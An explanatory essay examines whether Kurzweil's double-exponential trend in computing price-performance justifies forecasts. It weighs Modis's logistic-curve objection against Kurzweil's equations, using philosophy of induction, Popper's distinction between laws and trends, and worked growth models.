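# Can a double-exponential trend in computing be assumed to continue, and what law would justify the forecast?

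## The claim about computing and the objection to it

The price-performance of computing is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. The sum is usually $1,000, so a $500 machine that performs a billion calculations per second scores two billion. The figure rises when machines get faster or when they get cheaper at the same speed. It has grown more than a trillionfold since 1900.

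Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, holds that the growth has also been speeding up for more than a century, with price-performance taking less and less time to double. He expects this to continue and uses it to predict when future machines will arrive. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, objected in 2006 that the curve does not justify such dates. Their disagreement is about computers, but most of it would apply to any other trend, because it concerns what a person has to know about a curve before extending it.

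### Four ways of growing

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, meaning the time it takes to double at its current growth rate, then stays fixed. With a doubling time of T years and a starting value of x₀, the quantity after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year, and one that doubles every year grows by 100 per cent.

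In double-exponential growth the percentage itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Put another way, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, give or take a constant that depends on the units:

log x(t) = a + b · c^t, with b > 0 and c > 1.

However short the doubling time becomes, the quantity still has a finite value at every date.

The table shows two quantities that both start at 1. The first doubles every two years. The second has a doubling time that starts at four years and keeps shrinking by about 1.4 per cent a year, so that after a century it is down to one year.

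| Year | Exponential: value | Double exponential: doubling time in years | Double exponential: value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 25 | 5,800 | 2.8 | 180 |
| 50 | 34 million | 2.0 | 270,000 |
| 75 | 190 billion | 1.4 | 8.4 billion |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 125 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

The accelerating quantity stays smaller than the other until about year 91. At year 75 it is still less than a twentieth as large, but by year 125 it is about three million times larger.

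Numbers like these do not fit on an ordinary chart, so people who study computing use a logarithmic one, on which equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal factors. The exponential in the table gains 3.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) every 25 years, so it appears as a straight line. The double exponential gains 2.2 orders of magnitude in its first 25 years, then 3.2, 4.5, 6.4 and 9.0 in the 25-year periods that follow, so its line bends upward. An upward bend rules out a single exponential but does not establish a double one, because two straight lines of different slope, joined at a kink, can look much the same when the data points are scattered.

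Hyperbolic growth also bends upward on such a chart, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is x(t) = A / (D − t), which has no value when t reaches the date D. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the second two and the third one, infinitely many fit into eight years. Kurzweil does not predict this kind of growth, although his best-known book is titled *The Singularity Is Near* and mathematicians call such a point a "singularity". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to that book, he works through several equations that do reach infinity and rejects them because finite matter and energy can hardly hold infinite knowledge. He uses "singularity" to mean a period of change too fast for people to follow, with growth rates that stay finite.

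Logistic growth begins almost exactly like an exponential and ends flat. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, defines it by a rule: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains below a fixed ceiling. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the midpoint and α the steepness, the rule gives

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Long before the midpoint of a logistic process, nearly all of the growth still remains. The amount remaining hardly changes from year to year, so growth is nearly proportional to size, as in exponential growth. On an ordinary chart, the full process looks like a stretched letter S and is therefore called an S-curve. Modis calculates that when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent above it. Scattered data from the early part of the process can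 therefore hardly show where the ceiling lies, or even that there is one.

### Moore's law and the longer record

The best-known trend in computing is narrower than price-performance. Gordon Moore described it when he was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. An integrated circuit carries many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each, because they share the cost of the silicon and the package, but eventually so many finished circuits are faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

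Moore had little evidence for the trend. He drew the line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. He did check in the article that the projection was feasible: 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, nothing fundamental kept manufacturers from raising the share of working circuits, and heat could escape through the surface of a flat chip. None of this explains why the number should double every year rather than every three years. Moore wrote of the rate only that there was "no reason to believe it will not remain nearly constant" for ten years. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, lengthened the doubling time to two years, whereas in a double exponential the doubling time shortens. The observation became famous as Moore's law in this revised form.

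A count of components leaves out the circuit's speed, the quality of its design and the cost of the whole computer. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons that electrons on a chip with smaller transistors have less distance to travel, so a chip with twice the transistors also runs about twice as fast. By this reasoning, computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every year, while Moore's component count doubles every two years. Better designs add to this, for instance by letting a processor start one instruction before it has finished the last. The choice of measure also changes the size of the trend in practice. The economist William Nordhaus tracked performance instead of components in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and found that prices fell markedly faster than in the official statistics.

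Moore's law also cannot reach back before the integrated circuit, which dates from about 1958, and Kurzweil's claim depends on going back much further. It runs through five technologies, which he calls paradigms. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) he gives them in order:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those that tabulated the United States census of 1890;
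2. machines built from relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets;
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952 for the broadcaster CBS;
4. computers built from separate transistors;
5. integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law covers.

Kurzweil charted 49 machines in a 1999 book, where he described the upward bend as slight and allowed that a cautious reader might see a plain exponential. In a 2001 essay he treated the acceleration as a fact about the data, giving a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year at the time of writing. He repeated the sequence in his 2005 book. Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes, for example, until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum.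 But another technology has taken over each time, and he expects three-dimensional circuits to take over from flat chips. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies keep growing at least exponentially, from one technology to the next, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. From this thesis he concludes that "we can confidently predict its continuation".

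Others saw the same bend at about the same time. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted 150 computers and found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster growth after that. Computing power therefore doubled about every four years in the first period and every two in the second. The database researcher Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, reported that performance per price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic parts, and every year since 1985. He presents these as three growth curves, which would be three straight lines on a logarithmic chart, while Kurzweil sees one line that bends continuously.

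The agreement between Gray, Moravec and Kurzweil is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied largely on the same data about old machines. Gray names Moravec as a source of the figures, and Moravec's computer data are also among the sources for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. Their estimates agree closely for the 1990s but quite poorly for the early decades, when the doubling time is three, four or seven years depending on the source. The early decades matter a good deal because the steepness of a double exponential depends on the difference between early and late growth rates.

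### What Modis disputes

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objects that a pattern can support forecasts only if it represents a natural law that guarantees it will not change. In Modis's view, the double exponential represents no such law, and the law that governs growth is the logistic.

Kurzweil and Modis agree on more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but denies that computing will come near that limit this century. Modis accepts that a logistic process can look exponential for a long time. They disagree about whether anything justifies extending the accelerating curve over the decades before computing nears the limit. Kurzweil's reasons include the long, smooth record and the feedback by which better tools help make still better ones. Modis thinks that even a smooth record doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

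Exponential and double-exponential trends give very different forecasts even over short periods. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the two from 2023 to 2030. Computing becomes about 10 times cheaper over those seven years if the trend is exponential, and closer to 1,000 times cheaper if it is double-exponential. The author admits that both figures are rough, but they imply that a job costing $1 million in 2023 would cost about $100,000 in 2030 under the first trend and about $1,000 under the second.

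Over longer periods, the forecast dates depend heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049, based on his own estimate of what a brain computes. The second capacity is ten billion times the first, which takes about 33 doublings. If the doubling time had stopped shrinking at one year, those doublings would last until about 2056. At a steady two years, they would last until about 2089, forty years later than Kurzweil's date, with the rest of the forecast unchanged.

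Judging between Kurzweil and Modis first requires deciding what a law must do to support a forecast, and whether it is too much to demand a guarantee. The next step is to identify the formula Kurzweil wrote down and check whether it follows from his assumptions. Testing it against the data then requires a way to put a census tabulator and a graphics chip on the same scale, so that one can see whether the record curves steadily upward or consists of straight segments. Finally, the formula's results can be compared with the hardware that people have been able to buy since 2005.

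Even if a curve fitted all of this, a forecaster would need a reason to expect it to continue. Is the logistic curve a law of growth by the standard that Modis applies to Kurzweil? Does learning in production, research effort or the physics of shrinking transistors provide a better law? How much more improvement do physical limits allow, and how soon would each curve reach those limits? If there is no such law, what can a forecaster still say about price-performance, and with how large an error?

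## What a law must do before it can support a forecast

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked five members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis was one of them, and the journal published his critique the following year. Modis also finds fault with Kurzweil's data and with his measure of how well a curve fits, but the objection to the double exponential comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

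1. A pattern supports a forecast only as long as it represents a natural law that guarantees it will not change.
2. The double exponential represents no such law.
3. Therefore the double exponential does not support a forecast.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of Kurzweil has to reject one of them. Modis supports the second premise by arguing that double exponentials appear in Kurzweil's charts only where Kurzweil divides by price. Modis assumes that processor performance and processor cost each follow a logistic curve, and points out that the ratio of two logistics need not be a double exponential. With some parameters, the ratio grows more slowly than a plain exponential.

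Modis adds a comparison. Kurzweil criticises people who forecast by extending a straight line on ordinary graph paper, and Modis replies that he does the same thing on logarithmic paper. Strictly, a double exponential still bends on logarithmic paper, but one more step straightens it. Start from log x(t) = a + b · c^t, subtract a, and take the logarithm again:

log(log x(t) − a) = log b + t · log c.

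The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Any steadily rising curve can be made straight by rescaling the vertical axis, so the straightness of a line on a chart is no reason to extend it.

### Why a long record is not enough

Taken literally, Modis's first premise requires more than any science can deliver. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of bread of a certain appearance, which has always been nourishing and which people expect to nourish them next time. Hume considered two types of argument for such expectations, which *The Problem of Induction* calls demonstrative and probable. A demonstrative argument would work like a proof in geometry, but no such proof is possible because a loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction.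 A probable argument would rely on past experience, and so would assume that the future resembles the past, which is what it is meant to justify.

The same holds for the best laws of physics. In *Principle of induction*, Bertrand Russell grants that experience has found no exceptions to the laws of motion and gravitation so far, then asks what reason that gives anyone to expect none tomorrow. If a forecaster needed a guarantee that a pattern will continue, nobody could forecast anything, and neither Modis's logistic curve nor Kurzweil's curve would be justified. A fairer reading of the premise is that a forecaster needs some reason to expect a pattern to continue, other than the fact that it has continued so far.

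The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why past observations alone cannot justify a forecast. In a version of his example, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits both generalisations equally well. But if all emeralds are green, one first dug up in 2051 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Goodman concluded that without some test of which generalisations are lawlike, any body of data would "confirm" any prediction. He argued this from examples, and *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction* (Becker, 1977) supplied the general argument.

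It is easy to do the same to the record of computing. Suppose f(t) is the curve that Kurzweil draws through the logarithms of price-performance, and that his machines date from the years t₁, t₂, and so on up to tₙ. Now define another curve:

g(t) = f(t) + k · (t − t₁)(t − t₂) … (t − tₙ).

In each of those years one of the brackets is zero, so g equals f and fits every machine as well as f does. For any later year, one can choose k to give g any value. Depending on k, computing improves a millionfold by 2050 or falls back to its 1950 level.

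Nobody would forecast from g, because it is obviously contrived. But we can't learn that from the machines on the chart, since they fit g perfectly. Goodman's criterion was the past use of a description: people have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". This rules out g, but it does much less to settle the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. The exponential, the double exponential and the logistic are all smooth curves with a few adjustable constants. Forecasters have used exponentials and logistics for a long time and double exponentials far less, which is a reason for some caution about Kurzweil's curve but hardly refutes it.

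### Laws, trends and the conditions behind them

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticized thinkers such as Marx and John Stuart Mill for believing that history has laws of development that can be used to predict the future. He argued that they had confused laws with trends. A law applies wherever its conditions occur, whereas a statement of a trend describes one stretch of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he named technical progress among the trends that people mistake for laws.

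Trends can be real and have explanations, but they last only as long as the conditions that produce them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes an example Popper took from Marx, that societies tend to accumulate machinery and other means of production. This tendency would be unlikely to continue if the population were shrinking fast. But if the population had been growing throughout, someone who studied only the figures for machinery could not discover the dependence on population, however long the series.

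Popper's remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. Such conditions are easy to imagine for computing. Chip sales might stop covering the cost of new factories, or a war might cut off the supply of some essential machine. Flat chips might reach their limit ten years before three-dimensional circuits are ready. Each possibility reveals an assumption behind the forecast, which a careful forecaster would state as a condition. For example, if chip sales keep covering the cost of new factories, then price-performance will keep rising at a given rate.

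Kurzweil predicts dates without stating any conditions. Popper called such forecasts unconditional prophecies and accepted that science sometimes makes them. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they have laws of motion and know that the conditions for applying them will hold. The solar system is isolated by empty space, and its movements repeat. Popper thought that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and that modern society is none of these. The computer industry isn't either, because it draws in more money and engineers every decade and its designs don't repeat.

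Popper overstated the point in places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no prediction of any sort can rest on a trend, but granted that observing trends can be useful in practice. It is hard to see how observing trends could be useful if they were no guide to what comes next. The entry also cites the philosopher Richard Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible.

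Popper's argument about knowledge has a similar weakness. He reasoned that no society can predict its own future discoveries, and that the course of history depends on them. The price of computing in 2045 depends on inventions nobody has made yet. But according to an essay on the website Mises Wire, ignorance of future discoveries does not rule out knowing *some* things about the future. A forecaster might have good reason to expect cheaper computers without knowing what will be inside them.

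### How far a relation holds

Popper's distinction between universal laws and trends that may stop at any time leaves little room for anything in between, where most useful knowledge lies. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) proposed asking whether a generalisation is invariant, meaning that it would still hold if certain things changed. Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalisation can be invariant enough to explain things even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time or region.

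A spring that stretches one centimetre under a weight of 100 grams will stretch two centimetres under 200 grams and five under 500. Under 20 kilograms it will bend out of shape, and a different spring would follow a different rule. The relation is far from a fundamental law, but people build kitchen scales on it because they know the range in which it works. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point with an equation that gives the height of a plant from the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation holds over a far narrower range than the laws of physics, but a gardener can still use it to predict what more water would do. They reject the old view that true generalisations are either laws, which explain, or accidents, which do not.

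People can use an invariant relation to predict what would happen if they changed one of the things it relates. The double exponential relates price-performance to the calendar date, which nobody can change. Suppose a war shut every chip factory for five years. Once the factories reopened, price-performance might jump back to the old curve, or it might continue from where it stopped and stay five years behind permanently. We can't tell which from the formula, because it doesn't include factories.

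A formula in time can support a forecast if it rests on a relation that can be tested under changed conditions. The radioactivity of a sample halves in a fixed period, and physicists extend that curve with great confidence because every atom of a given type has the same chance of decaying in the next second. Anyone can test this rule by halving the number of atoms and checking that the number of decays also halves. Kurzweil's idea that better tools help people make still better tools might supply such a rule for computing, if someone can state how much the tools contribute and check it when the tools or the budgets change.

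### Forecasts without a known law

Modis's first premise also contains the word "only", and the history of astronomy is evidence against that restriction. Many centuries before Newton, Babylonian astronomers had no law of motion but predicted lunar eclipses from records of a pattern that repeated about every 18 years.

A defender of Modis could reply that the eclipse cycle did represent a natural law, although the Babylonians did not know it. His wording allows this, since a pattern might "represent" an undiscovered law. But if an undiscovered law is enough, Modis cannot dismiss the double exponential merely because Kurzweil has not named a law. Modis would have to show that none exists. Requiring the forecaster to know the law would mean that the Babylonians were not justified in predicting eclipses, which seems wrong given how well they did it.

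Life insurance is a harder case for the premise, because there may be no law to discover. An insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a one per cent chance of dying within the year, can expect about 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will usually fall between 940 and 1,060. No law of nature fixes the death rate at one per cent, and the insurer knows that an epidemic could double it. Insurers can still use the forecast to set premiums, because they know from many years of experience how wrong such forecasts tend to be.

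Goodman held that observations of green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" only if they also support "the next emerald will be green". The philosopher Elliott Sober treats this as a thesis that needs its own argument, because predicting the next case and confirming a general law are separate problems. An insurer needs to predict next year's deaths and does not need a universal law of mortality. Similarly, a company that plans to buy computers in three years needs far less to support its forecast than Kurzweil does when he gives dates forty years ahead.

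So "only" is too strong, but Modis is right that a pattern needs some backing. A forecaster can offer three sorts.

### Three standards for a forecast

A *strict law* holds without exception, as far as anyone knows, whatever people do. One example is the conservation of energy, which implies that no machine gives out more energy than it takes in. A single well-checked counterexample would refute such a law. Anyone forecasting from a strict law must show that the forecast follows from the law and measurable conditions. Strict laws are more useful for ruling things out than for predicting how fast something will improve. For example, we can predict from the conservation of energy that nobody will build a working perpetual-motion machine in 2045, but not how efficient engines will be that year.

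A *conditional law* is a relation that a known mechanism produces as long as stated conditions hold. The spring follows one. To forecast from such a law, the forecaster has to describe the mechanism, list the conditions, and give evidence that they will last until the forecast date. It also helps to show that the relation survived earlier changes in other circumstances. If a condition lapses, the forecast fails but the law may still be sound, as when someone hangs 20 kilograms on the spring. If all the conditions hold and the predicted result still does not appear, the supposed law is wrong. The forecaster has to list the conditions in advance so that he can't explain away a miss by finding one that happened to lapse.

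A *statistical regularity* is a pattern that nothing is known to guarantee, but whose past forecast errors someone has measured. A forecaster who relies on one, as the insurer does, does not need to identify a mechanism, but must show how well the same method would have predicted data not used to fit it, over periods as long as the one ahead. The forecast is then a range rather than a single figure. If the range is meant to contain the result four times out of five, the method is failing when results fall outside it much more often than one time in five, or nearly always on the same side. A close fit to old data does not measure forecast error, because the forecaster chose the curve after seeing the data.

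These standards support different degrees of confidence, and a curve can fail one and meet another. They apply to Modis as much as to Kurzweil. Before the logistic can count as a law of growth in computing, someone has to show that this growth depends on the distance to a fixed ceiling.

### Is technological progress like a gas?

In 2011 Kurzweil argued that the law of accelerating returns deserves to be called a law. He was answering Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, who had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that computers would not reach human-level intelligence by 2045. Much of their case, which AI Impacts summarises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, was about software. They said that faster machines are not enough, and that writing the software might require a scientific understanding of the brain that is unlikely to arrive in time.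 They also objected that Kurzweil's law is not a physical law, only an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered that many scientific laws describe the combined result of many smaller events. He gave the example of a gas, whose molecules each move at random. Nobody can predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that nobody can predict a particular project or inventor either, but that the overall price-performance of computing follows a predictable path.

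The comparison with a gas is a good reply to Popper's argument about future knowledge, because it shows how a total can be predictable when its parts are not. Whether it makes the trend a law depends on how closely computing resembles a gas. A gas is regular because it has an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently. The random variation in the sum of N independent contributions of similar size is roughly 1/√N of the total. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the variation is less than one part in a hundred billion. With 100 contributions, it would be about ten per cent.

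The obvious counterparts of the molecules are research projects, of which there are many thousands. But they are far from independent. Chip makers buy equipment from the same few suppliers, and a recession hits all of them at once. Even weak links of this kind do a lot of damage. If each project's result has variance σ² and any two results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

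As N grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million projects varies as much as the average of ten independent ones. Projects also contribute very unequally. The integrated circuit changed the price of computing for everybody, whereas no single molecule noticeably affects the pressure of a gas.

The sample is even smaller for the events on which Kurzweil's long-range forecast depends. Because each technology eventually levels off, the overall trend can continue only if a new one arrives in time. In his reply to Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil counts at least four such changes of technology so far. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, expects a period of slow growth between one S-curve and the next. Four cases are too few for accidents to average out, so the next change could well come late.

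A gas also has conserved quantities. When molecules collide in a sealed and insulated container, they exchange energy but the total stays the same, which fixes the average energy per molecule. It is hard to find a comparable quantity in computing, where research spending, the number of engineers and the difficulty of the problems they work on all change from year to year. Averaging over many projects could at best remove the scatter around the typical rate of progress. It could not be used to predict the typical rate in 2040, and Kurzweil's forecast requires that rate to keep rising. Left alone, the gas in the container settles to a constant temperature and pressure. To predict the temperature of a gas that is being heated, a physicist has to know how much heat is going in. The equivalent for computing would be a conditional law relating what people put into research and production to what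 they get out.

The analogy therefore makes it plausible that progress in computing is a statistical regularity, but one would have to measure how regular it is. In the same reply to Modis, Kurzweil accepts price-performance as the measure for computing. He insists that his law does not cover every exponential trend, because the number of internet users will obviously level off and the number of transistors on a chip belongs to a single paradigm. If growth in price-performance slowed permanently, he could not attribute the slowdown to the end of one paradigm, since his law spans them all.

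## Writing the double exponential as a formula

Kurzweil did write down how much better computers contribute to the making of still better ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he uses two quantities that change with time. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, so it is price-performance under another name. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He connects them with two assumptions:

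V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Here dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Under the assumption about V, every addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power, however much people already know. Under the assumption about dW/dt, knowledge grows faster when computers are more powerful, in exact proportion. Putting c₁ · W in place of V gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself:

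W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t).

Price-performance is a fixed multiple of W, so it grows exponentially too, at the same rate.

Nobody has a unit for W, and it drops out of the equations, leaving dV/dt = c₁c₂ · V, which merely defines exponential growth in price-performance. For the model to explain anything, someone would have to measure knowledge separately, perhaps by counting design improvements, and check that c₁ and c₂ had the same values for a census tabulator in 1900 as for a graphics chip today. A constant c₂ is especially doubtful because the equations leave out the work of engineers, who in 1900 designed tabulators with pencil and paper.

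### Adding a growing budget

These equations give a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's chart bends upward. To account for the bend, he adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially on their own:

N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Since V is computing power per unit of money, N · V is all the computing power that the money buys. Substituting as before gives

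dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W.

Knowledge still grows in proportion to itself, but the percentage rate is now c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially with the budget. The solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) · e^(c₄t)).

All of the acceleration comes from growth in the budget, N. If the budget levelled off, price-performance would keep growing, but at a constant percentage rate. The rate would also be constant if the budget kept rising while c₂ shrank at the rate c₄, because the fall in new knowledge per calculation would cancel the rise in the budget.

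Kurzweil's 2001 essay made the same assumptions but printed a different solution, which simplifies to an exponential of t². That formula is not a double exponential, because its growth rate rises by the same amount every year rather than by the same percentage. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) also gives the solution as exp(Ct²), although the 2005 appendix had corrected the error.

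Kurzweil saw the bend in his data first and then looked for an assumption that would produce it. That is a fine way to find a hypothesis, but the bend can't then serve as evidence that spending on computing caused it. Evidence would have to come from spending data, because in the model the growth rate of price-performance in any year is proportional to that year's spending.

### The fitted curve

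Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his machines from the twentieth century. With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900 the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations per second. S doubles whenever the exponent gains 0.301, the logarithm of 2. The exponent gains 0.0734 a year in 1900, and this yearly gain grows by a factor of 20.40/6.00 = 3.4 each century. Dividing 0.301 by the yearly gain gives the doubling time:

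doubling time in years = 4.1 / 3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 |

The formula agrees fairly well with the doubling times Kurzweil gives in words. Its doubling time averages 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950, where he says three, and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, where he says two. For the 1990s it gives 1.3 years, which is slower than his figure of close to one year, and it does not reach one year until 2015.

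His forecast dates come from the formula. S first exceeds 10¹⁶, his estimate for a human brain, in 2023. It passes 10²¹ in 2037, when one cent buys as much as $1,000 did in 2023, and 10²⁶, the capacity of ten billion brains, in 2049. The dates do not depend much on the brain estimate. Using the appendix's figure of 10¹⁹ for a more detailed simulation would delay the first date by only nine years.

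They depend much more on the constant −11.00, which sets how sharply the curve bends. Suppose we replace it with −20 and adjust the other two numbers so that the curve still passes through the same values in 1900 and 2000:

S = 10^(15 × (29.4/15)^((year − 1900)/100) − 20).

The two curves differ by a factor of about nine in 1950 and almost 200,000 in 2049. The date for ten billion brains moves from 2049 to 2067. The forecast for the mid-twenty-first century therefore depends largely on how accurately anyone can measure the performance of computers from around 1950.

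The type of calculation counted also changes in 2000, when the forecast begins. Kurzweil says the figures from then on assume the simple calculations that a neural network needs, which he estimates are at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. At the formula's growth rate for 2000, a factor of 100 equals about eight years of progress.

The formula matches the solution of Kurzweil's equations only if c₄, the growth rate of the budget, equals ln(3.4)/100, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Spending on computing would then have risen 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. The appendix gives a figure of about a trillion dollars a year for 2005, which would imply roughly $280 billion in 1900, when the industry sold adding machines and tabulators. Actual spending must have grown much faster, so the equations as printed do not fit the history of N.

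A defender could repair them by supposing that extra money has sharply diminishing returns. If spending had grown by 10 per cent a year, for example, doubling the budget would have to speed up the growth of knowledge by only about nine per cent. But because c₄ is small, the acceleration would disappear if research became 1.2 per cent less productive each year, with everything else in the model unchanged.

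Under Kurzweil's equations, a five-year shutdown of every chip factory would lower price-performance permanently. If knowledge had stopped growing from 2000 to 2005 while the budget kept rising, growth would have resumed at its usual rate for 2005, but from a lower starting point, and price-performance would have stayed about 19 times below the old curve. Kurzweil writes in the same appendix that the economy "snaps back" after a recession to where it would otherwise have been, but nothing in his equations would make computing do the same.

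### The exponent on knowledge

Economists who model research use a more general equation, in which the stock of knowledge can have any exponent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this type. They write the exponent as φ, the Greek letter phi. With φ in Kurzweil's equation and its constants gathered into k and c, it becomes

dW/dt = k · e^(ct) · W^φ.

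If φ is 1, twice the knowledge makes discovery twice as fast. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still speeds up discovery, but each addition helps less. If φ is below 0, discovery slows as knowledge grows, because the easy discoveries have been made and the remaining ones are harder. Kurzweil's two proportional assumptions together imply that φ is exactly 1.

For any other value, the solution is

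W^(1−φ) = W₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ) · (k/c) · (e^(ct) − 1).

The equation gives a double exponential only when φ = 1. When φ is below 1, the right-hand side eventually grows like e^(ct), so W grows like e^(ct/(1−φ)), which is an ordinary exponential, however fast W grew at first. When φ is above 1, the factor (1 − φ) is negative, and the right-hand side falls to zero at some date. Because the exponent on the left is also negative, W becomes infinite at that date.

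The table shows how small the margin is on either side. In every row, the doubling time starts at 4.1 years, the value Kurzweil's formula gives for 1900, and resources grow at 1.2 per cent a year.

| φ | Doubling time in 2000 | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 years | settles at 28 years |
| 0.9 | 5.2 years | settles at 5.7 years |
| 0.99 | 1.6 years | settles at 0.57 years |
| 1 | 1.2 years | keeps shrinking but never reaches zero |
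| 1.01 | 0.8 years | infinite price-performance in 2072 |
| 1.1 | none | infinite price-performance in 1944 |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a Type I explosion, in which growth accelerates without limit but stays finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date. They classify Kurzweil's forecast as Type I, which requires φ in his equation to be exactly 1.

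Anyone fitting the equation to data would adjust the other constants along with φ, and doing so further weakens the case for the forecast. With φ at 0.97 and resources growing at 2.2 per cent a year, the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.0 in 1950 and 1.3 in 2000. These figures are so close to Kurzweil's that it would be hard to tell the two formulas apart using scattered data on old machines. But in this version the doubling time never falls below 0.95 years, and in 2050 it is still 1.06 years, compared with 0.65 in Kurzweil's formula.

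Trammell and Korinek think that φ has been below 1 in the past. The number of researchers has long been growing, so if φ had been 1 or more, technology should have advanced at an ever-increasing rate, which it has not. They are writing about the whole economy, for which they cite an estimate of about −2, and φ might be different for computing.

### Where the budget comes from

Sandberg objects that Kurzweil gives no reason why resources should grow at a steady rate of their own. If better computers make people richer, or are simply more worth buying, then N should depend on W. Kurzweil himself writes in the 2001 essay that people devote greater resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but his equation for N leaves this feedback out.

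Putting spending back into the formula changes the outcome completely. Suppose a tenfold improvement in price-performance attracts only 26 per cent more money. Spending is then proportional to W^0.1, and φ is effectively 1.1. If growth starts at the formula's rate for 2000, price-performance becomes infinite about 17 years later.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had proposed a model with a stronger feedback. In it, people spend money on artificial researchers, and the more of them there are, the faster computing power per dollar doubles. Sandberg calculates that this model reaches infinity between about five and 22 years after machines match human ability, depending on how much people spend.

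Kurzweil's appeal to finite matter is a weaker reason to prefer the double exponential than it looks. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite forces at zero distance, and physicists don't use it there. Sandberg makes the same point about growth models. A model that reaches infinity in 2060 is certainly wrong about that year, but it might still give the best forecast for 2030.

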